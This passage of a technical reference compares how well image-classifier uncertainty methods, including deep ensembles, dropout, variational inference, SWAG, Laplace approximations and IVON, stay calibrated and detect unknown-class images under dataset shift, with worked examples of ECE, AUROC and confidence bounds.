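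| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Mean ECE, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.194 |
| With a temperature | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.088 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.161 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.187 |

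Temperature scaling lowers every figure in the ordinary network's row by 0.026 to 0.035, much as in the two-class example. The ensemble's advantage grows with the damage, from 0.035 at the lower quartile to 0.111 at the upper quartile. This may be because separately trained networks disagree more on badly damaged images, so averaging lowers the confidence more.

Ovadia and colleagues found that all the methods had similarly low ECEs under mild corruption and that the ensemble had a lower ECE than the others as severity increased. ECE rose at every step from clean images to severity 5 for the other five methods, but not for the ensemble. The ensemble may have been underconfident on clean images, like some recent networks with fixed weights, so that falling accuracy at first brought it closer to the diagonal.

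Such a head start cannot explain the whole advantage, because the ensemble also made better predictions. Its median Brier score was 0.667, compared with 0.733 for the ordinary network, and its median NLL was 2.45, compared with 2.91. The ensemble's larger total number of weights does not seem to explain it either, because on CIFAR-10, networks with twice as many filters were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. Most of the benefit of ensembling came from the first five networks.

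Dropout's results on ImageNet are less consistent. Dropout more than halved the ordinary network's median ECE, but its median Brier score (0.754) and NLL (3.05) were worse than the ordinary network's. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling, but on ImageNet's corrupted images this is true only for ECE. They tuned every method's settings on the other data sets but not on ImageNet, where dropout was very sensitive to the dropout rate in the VOGN experiments.

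#### Random weights in the last layer only

Last-layer variational inference did not improve the median ECE. One likely reason is that all the draws share the same features. If blur causes the earlier layers to produce the features of an orange from an image of a goldfish, every draw of the last layer receives those features, and the draws can differ only in how they map them to class probabilities. In a test on CIFAR-10, taking more draws made little difference to either last-layer method.

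Ovadia and colleagues also write that last-layer dropout did worse than an ordinary network on shifted images. The median ECEs on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, at 0.136 for last-layer dropout and 0.127 for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout had the lower median ECE, 0.071 against 0.102, and was about as well calibrated as a network with a fitted temperature.

#### Full variational inference

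Ovadia and colleagues did not report ImageNet results for a variational distribution over all the weights because they found it difficult to get working there. Even for CIFAR-10, they had to make major changes to their 20-layer ResNet. They gave only one layer in each residual branch a weight distribution, removed batch normalization and replaced the activation function. The resulting network had a median ECE of 0.064 on corrupted images, compared with 0.127 for an ordinary network and 0.049 for a network with a fitted temperature.

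On MNIST's handwritten digits, the method was the least accurate on ordinary images but had by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. This ranking did not hold on the larger image sets, which is a reason to be careful with results from digits alone.

### Training a network to be uncertain when it is wrong

Krishnan and Tickoo managed to train a variational ResNet-50 on ImageNet by starting from PyTorch's pretrained weights. They centred both the prior and the weight distribution on these weights, set each weight's initial standard deviation to half its absolute value, and trained for 50 more epochs. In a second version, they added a loss that penalises confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers:

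1. Average the predictions of several weight draws for each training image and compute the entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. It is zero if one class has all the probability, and highest if all classes are equally likely.
2. Call the prediction "certain" if its entropy is at or below a threshold, and "uncertain" otherwise. The threshold lies halfway between the average entropies of right and wrong answers early in training.
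3. Count the right and certain answers (RC), the right and uncertain (RU), the wrong and certain (WC), and the wrong and uncertain (WU).
4. Add the following loss to the variational objective, with a weight of 3:

   ln(1 + (RU + WC)/(RC + WU)).

Suppose a network classifies a batch of 100 images and is right and certain on 60, right and uncertain on 15, wrong and certain on 10, and wrong and uncertain on 15. The loss is ln(1 + 25/75) = 0.29. If the network becomes uncertain about five of the 10 images it was wrong and certain on, the loss falls to 0.22. Whole-number counts have no useful gradient, so the method replaces them with smooth functions of each image's confidence and entropy.

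This loss rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, which is not the same as calibration. Classifier B from the start of this reference is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.90 on 600 images and 0.65 on 400. If the threshold falls between the two groups, 540 answers are right and certain and 140 are wrong and uncertain, so the loss is ln(1 + 320/680) = 0.39, well above its minimum of zero. Lowering it would not necessarily improve calibration, so the measured ECE is a real test of the method.

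| ResNet-50, severity 5, mean over 16 corruptions | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.194 | 5.23 | 0.964 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.088 | 4.60 | 0.888 |
| Variational network | 0.119 | 4.87 | 0.922 |
| Variational network with a temperature | 0.080 | 4.86 | 0.914 |
| Variational network with the added loss | 0.054 | 4.71 | 0.900 |

The version with the added loss has the lowest ECE, but the ensemble still has the better NLL and Brier score. All these predictions are poor, with Brier scores not far below the 0.999 that a classifier would get by giving all 1,000 classes equal probability. On the worst quarter of the corruptions, the ordinary network's Brier score is above 1.05, which is worse than that of the equal probabilities.

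It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from random weights. The variational networks started from different pretrained weights than the networks in the 2019 comparison and had 50 more epochs of training, and Krishnan and Tickoo give no results for the mean network. The added loss can improve calibration without any sampling. When they applied it to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with fixed weights, ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.232 at severity 5 and from 0.046 to 0.034 on clean images.

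The temperature in the fourth row of the table is also unusual, because Krishnan and Tickoo chose it by minimising their own loss on clean training images instead of the NLL. This temperature lowered ECE by 0.039, close to the 0.034 reduction from an ordinary temperature on the network with fixed weights.

With the added loss, ECE on ImageNet depended only weakly on severity (rank correlation 0.31 across clean images and the five levels). Krishnan and Tickoo take this as a sign of robustness. As with the ensemble, though, underconfidence on clean images could produce the same pattern.

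Entropy can also help flag damaged images before anyone knows whether the predictions are right. On ImageNet, a randomly chosen image with the strongest Gaussian blur had higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one 97.6% of the time with the added loss, 95.5% with the ensemble and 93.4% with the ordinary network. The ensemble did slightly better on several kinds of noise, and changes in brightness were hard to detect with any method.

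A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 tests of sampled weights on ImageNet-C, although some may exist. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) excludes comparisons of Bayesian training methods, and Hekler and colleagues tested only networks with fixed weights. The ImageNet figures above therefore predate IVON.

### From CIFAR-10 to STL-10

Shifts can also come from testing on photographs from a different source. Maddox and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them, without further training, on STL-10. The two datasets share nine of their ten classes, but STL-10 has monkeys in place of frogs.

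| Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 | ECE on STL-10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD weights | 0.156 |
| Averaged weights with a temperature | 0.137 |
| SWAG | 0.102 |

SWAG lowered ECE by 0.054 compared with the ordinary weights, nearly three times as much as weight averaging and a temperature did together. On ImageNet's ordinary images, the single temperature had given a lower ECE than SWAG, so the advantage of sampling appeared only under shift. SWAG made the network less overconfident on the new photographs, but the network was still not well calibrated. Its ECE of 0.102 was higher than that of any ImageNet network in the same study, including the uncorrected ones.

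*Collapsed Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) uses the same transfer test with a VGG-16 and a 164-layer ResNet. Its method samples most of the weights but averages over a few last-layer weights (ten in the CIFAR-10 networks) by direct calculation. With the same number of samples, it did better than SWAG in most evaluations on CIFAR and STL-10.

### Why a near-exact posterior can do worse

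Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that sampling weights from a closer approximation to the posterior can reduce accuracy under shift. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, their 20-layer ResNet sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was only 44%, against 69% for the ordinarily trained network.

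They found similar failures with smaller networks. On MNIST digits with added fog or changed brightness, one sampled convolutional network did no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. On CIFAR-10 images, the sampled networks were less accurate than a single ordinary network under all four kinds of noise. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise, but only a little on average.

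#### Weights that the training images leave undetermined

The simplest case involves pixels that are black in every training image, such as those in the corners of MNIST digits. In a fully connected network, the failure develops as follows:

1. The first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight. A black pixel has the value zero, so the product is zero whatever the weight is.
2. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on this weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule leaves the weight's distribution exactly as it was before training.
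3. Every draw from the posterior gives the weight a new random value from the prior. In ordinary training, weight decay pushes the same weight towards zero.
4. Noise in a test image makes the corner pixels non-zero. The ordinary network multiplies them by almost zero and ignores them, but each draw multiplies them by random numbers and passes the result on to the next layer.

Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The input to a neuron then gains a random term with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5² × 0.1²) = 0.5. Averaging over draws does not cancel its effect, because the network is not linear. If the neuron's input would otherwise be zero, its average output after a ReLU is 0.20 instead of 0.

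Black pixels are only a special case. Suppose two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in the training images. The first layer computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂).

The last term is zero for every training image, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. The difference between the weights stays as random as it was under the prior, and it affects the output once noise makes the pixels unequal. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same happens for any linear relation that holds in all the training images. In a convolutional network, the relation has to hold in all the small patches that the first layer's filters are applied to.

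This explains why the type of corruption matters. Noise changes each pixel separately and easily breaks such relations, whereas rotating or moving a digit mostly preserves them. The sampled networks did best on rotation, scaling and similar changes.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by finding the directions in which MNIST's pixels vary most and least. Along the directions with the least variation, the sampled first-layer weights had almost exactly the prior's distribution, while ordinary training had set them close to zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions reduced the sampled network's accuracy but barely affected the ordinarily trained one. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions.

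#### Why rougher approximations escape

A deep ensemble averages networks trained in the ordinary way, and in all of them weight decay has pushed the weights that the training data don't determine towards zero. Monte Carlo dropout multiplies trained weights by random masks, so a weight near zero stays near zero. SWAG fits its distribution to the weights visited during training. If a pixel is black in every training image, only weight decay moves the weights attached to it, so those weights should vary little during training.

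Variational inference with independent weights can underestimate variance, which would help keep the unwanted random term small on noisy images. In the earlier example where the data fixed only the sum of two weights, it gave their difference a variance of 0.02 instead of the correct 2. This protection would not apply to pixels that are always black, because the variational objective is lowest when the weight keeps the full width of the prior.

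These experiments measured accuracy, not ECE. Random weights also make the draws disagree, which lowers confidence. A sampled network with 44% accuracy could therefore be well calibrated if its mean confidence fell to about 0.44. Most users would still prefer the ordinary network's 69% accuracy, even with some overconfidence.

#### A prior based on the training images

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training images do not vary:

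p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the input pixels, or of the patches in a convolutional network. The number α sets the prior's overall width, and ε is a small constant that keeps the variance above zero. In a direction where the training images have variance v, the prior variance is αv + ε. If two pixels are always equal, the difference between their weights has a prior variance of only 2ε, so noise in those pixels has little effect. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

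With this prior, sampled networks became more robust to all the corruptions and shifts tested, both for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The improvement was largest for noise and for images from other collections, and accuracy became competitive with that of a deep ensemble of ten networks. But the sampled CIFAR-10 network still did worse than an ordinary one on images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST improved much only with a further prior that constrains the sum of the weights. The first prior also covers only the first layer, and neurons that output zero for every training image cause the same problem in deeper layers.

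The effect could be weaker on ImageNet, because exact linear relations between pixels are unlikely to hold across 1.28 million varied photographs. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, though, so the images still vary very little in some directions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs so much computation that Izmailov and colleagues could test it only on small networks and data sets.

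## Confidence on images of unknown classes

Every answer on an unknown-class image is wrong, so the ECE on such images is the mean confidence. A network can lower it by becoming less confident on all images, which would not help anyone decide which answers to ignore. Researchers therefore compare the network's confidence on images of unknown classes with its confidence on images of known classes.

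### Entropy, AUROC and false-positive rate

A detector gives each image a score and rejects the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the confidence. Another is the predictive entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which for 1,000 classes ranges from 0 to ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. The elephant photograph has an entropy of about 0.6. Predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, at a confidence of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 if one other class has all the remaining probability and 4.1 if the other 999 classes share it equally.

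Two measures show how well a score separates known from unknown images. AUROC is the chance that a known image has a higher confidence than an unknown one, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The survey of 523 classifiers applied the same measure to right and wrong answers. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of unknown images accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, so a lower rate is better.

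Suppose a network produces these confidences on 20 known and 10 unknown images:

| Confidence | Known images | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 6 |

The 20 known and ten unknown images form 200 pairs of one known and one unknown image. Each of the ten known images with confidence 0.95 has higher confidence than nine of the unknown images, and each of the other ten has higher confidence than six. The known image therefore has the higher confidence in 150 of the 200 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 known images and four of the ten unknown ones, so the false-positive rate is 0.40.

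### Why detection and calibration differ

Both measures depend only on how the images rank by confidence. Halving every confidence in the example changes neither measure, but it lowers the mean confidence on known images from 0.81 to 0.405. If the network is right on 81% of those images, it is now badly underconfident.

Conversely, the earlier classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero on known images but an AUROC of only 0.5.

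Images of unknown classes can still make a calibrated classifier overconfident in use. Suppose a network is calibrated on known classes, but a tenth of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.80 belong to unknown classes. Its accuracy at that confidence is then 0.72. A good detector would remove most of these unknown images before anyone relied on the confidence.

### Fixed weights far from the training data

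Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network with fixed weights becomes almost certain about nearly any input if one scales the input up far enough. Their argument covers convolutions, shortcuts and pooling, and goes as follows:

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore splits into finitely many regions, and within each one the logits are Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a.
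2. Multiply all the pixels of an image x by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the scaled image cannot return to a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one for good.
3. From then on, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. The gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns growing gaps into a confidence that approaches 1.

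The proof assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region, which should hold for practically any trained network. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by 2 only means that α has to be twice as large.

Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and 8.1 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

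### How random weights limit the confidence

Kristiadi and colleagues showed that, with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data, because the spread of the logit grows along with its mean. Making only the last layer's weights random is enough.

Let φ be the features that enter the last layer, and let the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. The lead of one class over the other then has mean μ · φ and variance φᵀΣφ. With the sigmoid approximation used earlier, the averaged prediction has an effective lead of

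z = (μ · φ) / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ in absolute value. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance of the weights in their least uncertain direction, then φᵀΣφ is at least λ‖φ‖². The length of the features cancels, which leaves

confidence ≤ sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) ).

The right-hand side does not depend on the image, so scaling the image up cannot raise the confidence above it. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar limit for inputs far from the data when all layers have random weights.

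As an example, suppose the lead is 2α on average, and compare two standard deviations:

| Scale α | Fixed weights | Standard deviation α | Standard deviation 4α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

At a large scale, each draw of the weights gives one of the two classes a probability close to 1. The averaged confidence is then the share of draws that predict the leading class. For a standard deviation of α, that share is 0.98, so the approximation is slightly too low.

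### A limit can still be high

A limit of 0.96 or 0.98 would be little help in detecting images of unknown classes. The limit is low only if the weights vary a lot relative to their means, which can make the network underconfident on ordinary images.

Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with more than two classes, where their proof does not apply. The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the distant noise consists of random images multiplied by 2,000.

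| Method | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | Confidence, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | Confidence, distant noise | AUROC, distant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.971 | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.109 |
| With a temperature | 0.954 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.100 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.928 | 0.459 | 0.964 | 0.174 | 1.000 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.884 | 0.433 | 0.955 | 0.607 | 0.896 |
| Laplace, Kronecker factors | 0.865 | 0.430 | 0.948 | 0.618 | 0.876 |

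The ordinary network is usually more confident about the distant noise than about real test images, which is why its AUROC is far below 0.5. All three Laplace versions correct this. However, Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior partly to give low confidence on random noise, so this test favours their method.

The gains on house numbers (SVHN) are much smaller. Last-layer Laplace lowers the mean confidence from 0.625 to 0.459 but raises the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. The version with Kronecker factors has the lowest confidence on SVHN, but also the lowest AUROC, because its confidence on CIFAR-10 images falls too.

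Last-layer Laplace can be overconfident even on noise far from the training data. With a network trained on MNIST, it had a confidence of 0.999 on such noise and an AUROC of 0.096. The Kronecker-factored version lowered the confidence to 0.556.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) addressed this weakness in a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. The variance of an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network grows only with the square of the distance from the data. They add a Gaussian process, which amounts to infinitely many extra ReLU features, so that the variance grows with the cube. If the lead is 2α and its variance α³, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.58 at α = 100, and keeps falling towards 0.5. The Gaussian process can be added to an already trained Bayesian network and does not affect its predictions near the data.

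*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem without random weights by adding one extra class, whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes far from the training data. For example, a logit that grows with the square of α would have this effect because it eventually exceeds every logit that grows in proportion to α.

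### Real photographs are not far away

Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph multiplied by 2,000 is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. But when they clipped the scaled noise to valid pixel values, ordinary networks still had a confidence above 0.95 on at least 98.7% of the images.

A photograph of an unknown class can also closely resemble the training images. Hein and colleagues compared several kinds of unknown images, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They also tried a training method called ACET, in which the weights are not stochastic. Half of each training batch consists of noise images. ACET searches near each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident, then trains the network to give low confidence on that version.

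| Unknown images | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, ACET | False-positive rate, ordinary training | False-positive rate, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.000 |
| SVHN | 0.850 | 0.981 | 0.783 | 0.118 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.715 | 0.711 |
| ImageNet classes unlike CIFAR-10's | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.698 | 0.678 |

ACET eliminated overconfidence on noise and nearly eliminated it on house numbers, but made practically no difference on photographs of other objects. A method that lowers confidence far from the training data may therefore not lower it on the unknown images a photograph classifier is most likely to receive. This is also a reason for caution about the tests of random weights below, because SVHN, the house-number dataset, is one of the most common test sets.

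### IVON and other methods on CIFAR-10

Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN and on Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The last column repeats the calibration of the same methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Flowers102 | ECE, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.870 | 0.882 | 0.053 |
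| Laplace, last layer | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.024 |
| VOGN | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.008 |

IVON's AUROC on SVHN is 0.025 higher than SGD's, which means that IVON ranks about 892 of every 1,000 pairs correctly instead of 867. The improvement is probably real, because the standard deviation over five training runs is 0.010 for SGD and 0.004 for IVON. The differences between IVON, VOGN and SWAG are too small to rank the three methods.

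The table also shows that calibration does not predict detection very well. SWAG detects unknown images as well as IVON but has three times its ECE. Dropout has the same ECE as IVON but a lower AUROC on both sets. Bayes by Backprop is worse calibrated than SGD but detects flowers better.

Shen and colleagues give no detection results for IVON's mean network, so it is unclear how much of IVON's improvement comes from sampling. The choice of network and training recipe seems to matter more than the choice of method. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC on SVHN of 0.850 in Hein and colleagues' tests, 0.867 in Shen and colleagues' and 0.958 in Kristiadi and colleagues'.

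Shen and colleagues also list false-positive rates, but these do not fit the rest of their results. For SGD on SVHN, the rate is 0.207 at 95% recall. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, this implies an error of (0.05 + 0.207)/2, or about 13%, but the listed detection error is 18.8%. The AUROC values are therefore safer to use.

### SWAG with five unknown classes

House numbers and flowers look quite different from most CIFAR-10 photographs. Maddox and colleagues ran a harder test by training a wide ResNet on only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and using the other five as unknown. They made one histogram of the predictive entropy for known images and one for unknown images, and measured how much the two differ:

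D = KL(known ‖ unknown) + KL(unknown ‖ known).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on variational training. D is zero if the histograms are identical and increases the more they differ.

| Method | D |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| SGD | 3.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.04 |
| SGD with a temperature | 2.98 |
| SWAG, diagonal only | 2.27 |
| Averaged weights | 1.68 |

In the scores Maddox and colleagues report, SGD beat dropout, and the diagonal form of SWAG came second to last, well behind temperature scaling. These scores contradict the paper's claims that SWAG and dropout did best and that both forms of SWAG separated the images more clearly than the other methods.

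Sampling looks better when compared with averaged weights. SWAG samples from a distribution whose mean is the averaged weights, and this raised D from 1.68 to 3.31. But averaging had lowered D from the ordinary network's 3.14, so SWAG ended up only slightly ahead of that network.

This lead of 0.17 is weak evidence, because D is very sensitive to nearly empty bins. Maddox and colleagues smoothed the histograms by 10⁻⁷ to avoid dividing by zero. A single bin with 1.4% of the unknown images and no known ones therefore adds 0.014 × ln(0.014/10⁻⁷), or about 0.17, to D. D also does not show which group has the higher entropy. An AUROC would have avoided both problems.

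### The Sketched Lanczos score

The kernel-projected posterior suggests a way to detect unknown images without drawing any weights, because its logits vary most on images unlike the training data. In 2024, the Danish group behind it introduced the Sketched Lanczos score, which estimates this variance directly:

1. Find the changes in the weights that most affect the network's predictions on the training images. The Lanczos algorithm does this using only products of a matrix with vectors, so it never has to store the full matrix.
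2. Compress each of these directions with a random projection that roughly preserves lengths and angles. This is the "sketch".
3. For a new image, calculate how the logits change with the weights and compress the result in the same way.
4. Remove the part that lies along the stored directions. The squared length of the remainder is the score, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar image.

A hundred directions for a ResNet-50 contain 2.56 billion numbers, which take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The compression reduces this to 0.4 gigabytes if the sketch keeps a million numbers per direction.

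The group reports state-of-the-art detection for large models, in tests that include the ImageNet Swin transformer mentioned earlier. The score does not change the class probabilities, so it can improve detection without affecting ECE.

### Whether exact Bayesian inference would detect unknown images

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that there is no general reason to expect the exact posterior to do well on detection tests. Bayesian inference describes which functions remain plausible after training, and whether these functions disagree about unfamiliar inputs depends on which functions the prior allowed. Many papers nonetheless use detection tests to judge approximations to the posterior, which suggests that the exact posterior would do well on them.

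They give the example of a prior with only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs unlike any in the training data. A slightly more realistic case is a straight line through the origin with an unknown slope. A single exact measurement away from the origin fixes the slope, so the prediction is certain at any distance from the measured point.

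For neural networks, D'Angelo and Henning used the fact that a very wide network with a suitable prior behaves like a Gaussian process, for which exact inference is possible in regression. A Gaussian process has a kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The posterior variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the βᵢ depend on the data and on x. With the popular RBF kernel, k(x, x) is constant and k(x, xᵢ) shrinks as the distance grows. The variance is therefore low near the training data and high elsewhere, which is what a detector needs. With one exact training point, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

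Unlike the RBF kernel, the kernel of a ReLU network has a prior variance that changes from input to input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between its covariance and distance. On a simple two-dimensional problem, its uncertainty followed the training data less closely than that of the RBF kernel. Finite-width networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly, so infinite width alone does not explain the result.

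One experiment used a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to tell two MNIST digits apart. The network was much more uncertain about the most uncertain test digit than about the least uncertain picture of clothing. This example shows that the two groups overlap, but not how often.

A prior that improves predictions can make detection worse. When the true function was periodic, a prior that allowed only periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But its predictions were confident even far outside the training range, because periodic functions repeat the same pattern there.

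One reply is that the prior can be changed. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine or RBF activations have more suitable kernels, and the infinite-feature method is designed to add variance far from the data. But the useful behaviour then comes from a deliberate choice of prior and not from Bayesian inference as such, which is D'Angelo and Henning's main point. They also demonstrate good behaviour only on problems with few dimensions.

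Another reply is that a method can be useful without a guarantee. The limit on confidence far from the data holds for any Gaussian with some variance in every direction, even one that doesn't resemble the posterior. IVON and SWAG also detected unknown images somewhat better than SGD. D'Angelo and Henning accept that Bayesian networks sometimes have an advantage but describe it as often only marginal, which fits the CIFAR-10 results.

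### Detection on ImageNet

Apart from the Swin test, all the detection results above come from networks trained on small images with at most 100 classes. These results may not hold on ImageNet, where many unknown classes closely resemble one of the 1,000 known ones. The Swin test does not show whether they do, because it measures a separate variance score rather than the confidence of an averaged prediction.

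The closest ImageNet results for ensembles come from Krishnan and Tickoo, whose deep ensemble was slightly better than an ordinary network at flagging strongly blurred images of known classes. But a network that detects blur well could still be poor at detecting unknown classes.

A direct test of what weight sampling adds would compare the AUROC of the mean network with that of 64 draws. It could use the ResNet-50 that Shen and colleagues trained on ImageNet and the unknown-class images that Yang and colleagues collected. Shen and colleagues report no detection results for this network. Variance propagation barely improved its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images, which suggests the gain would be small, although telling known classes from unknown ones is a different task.
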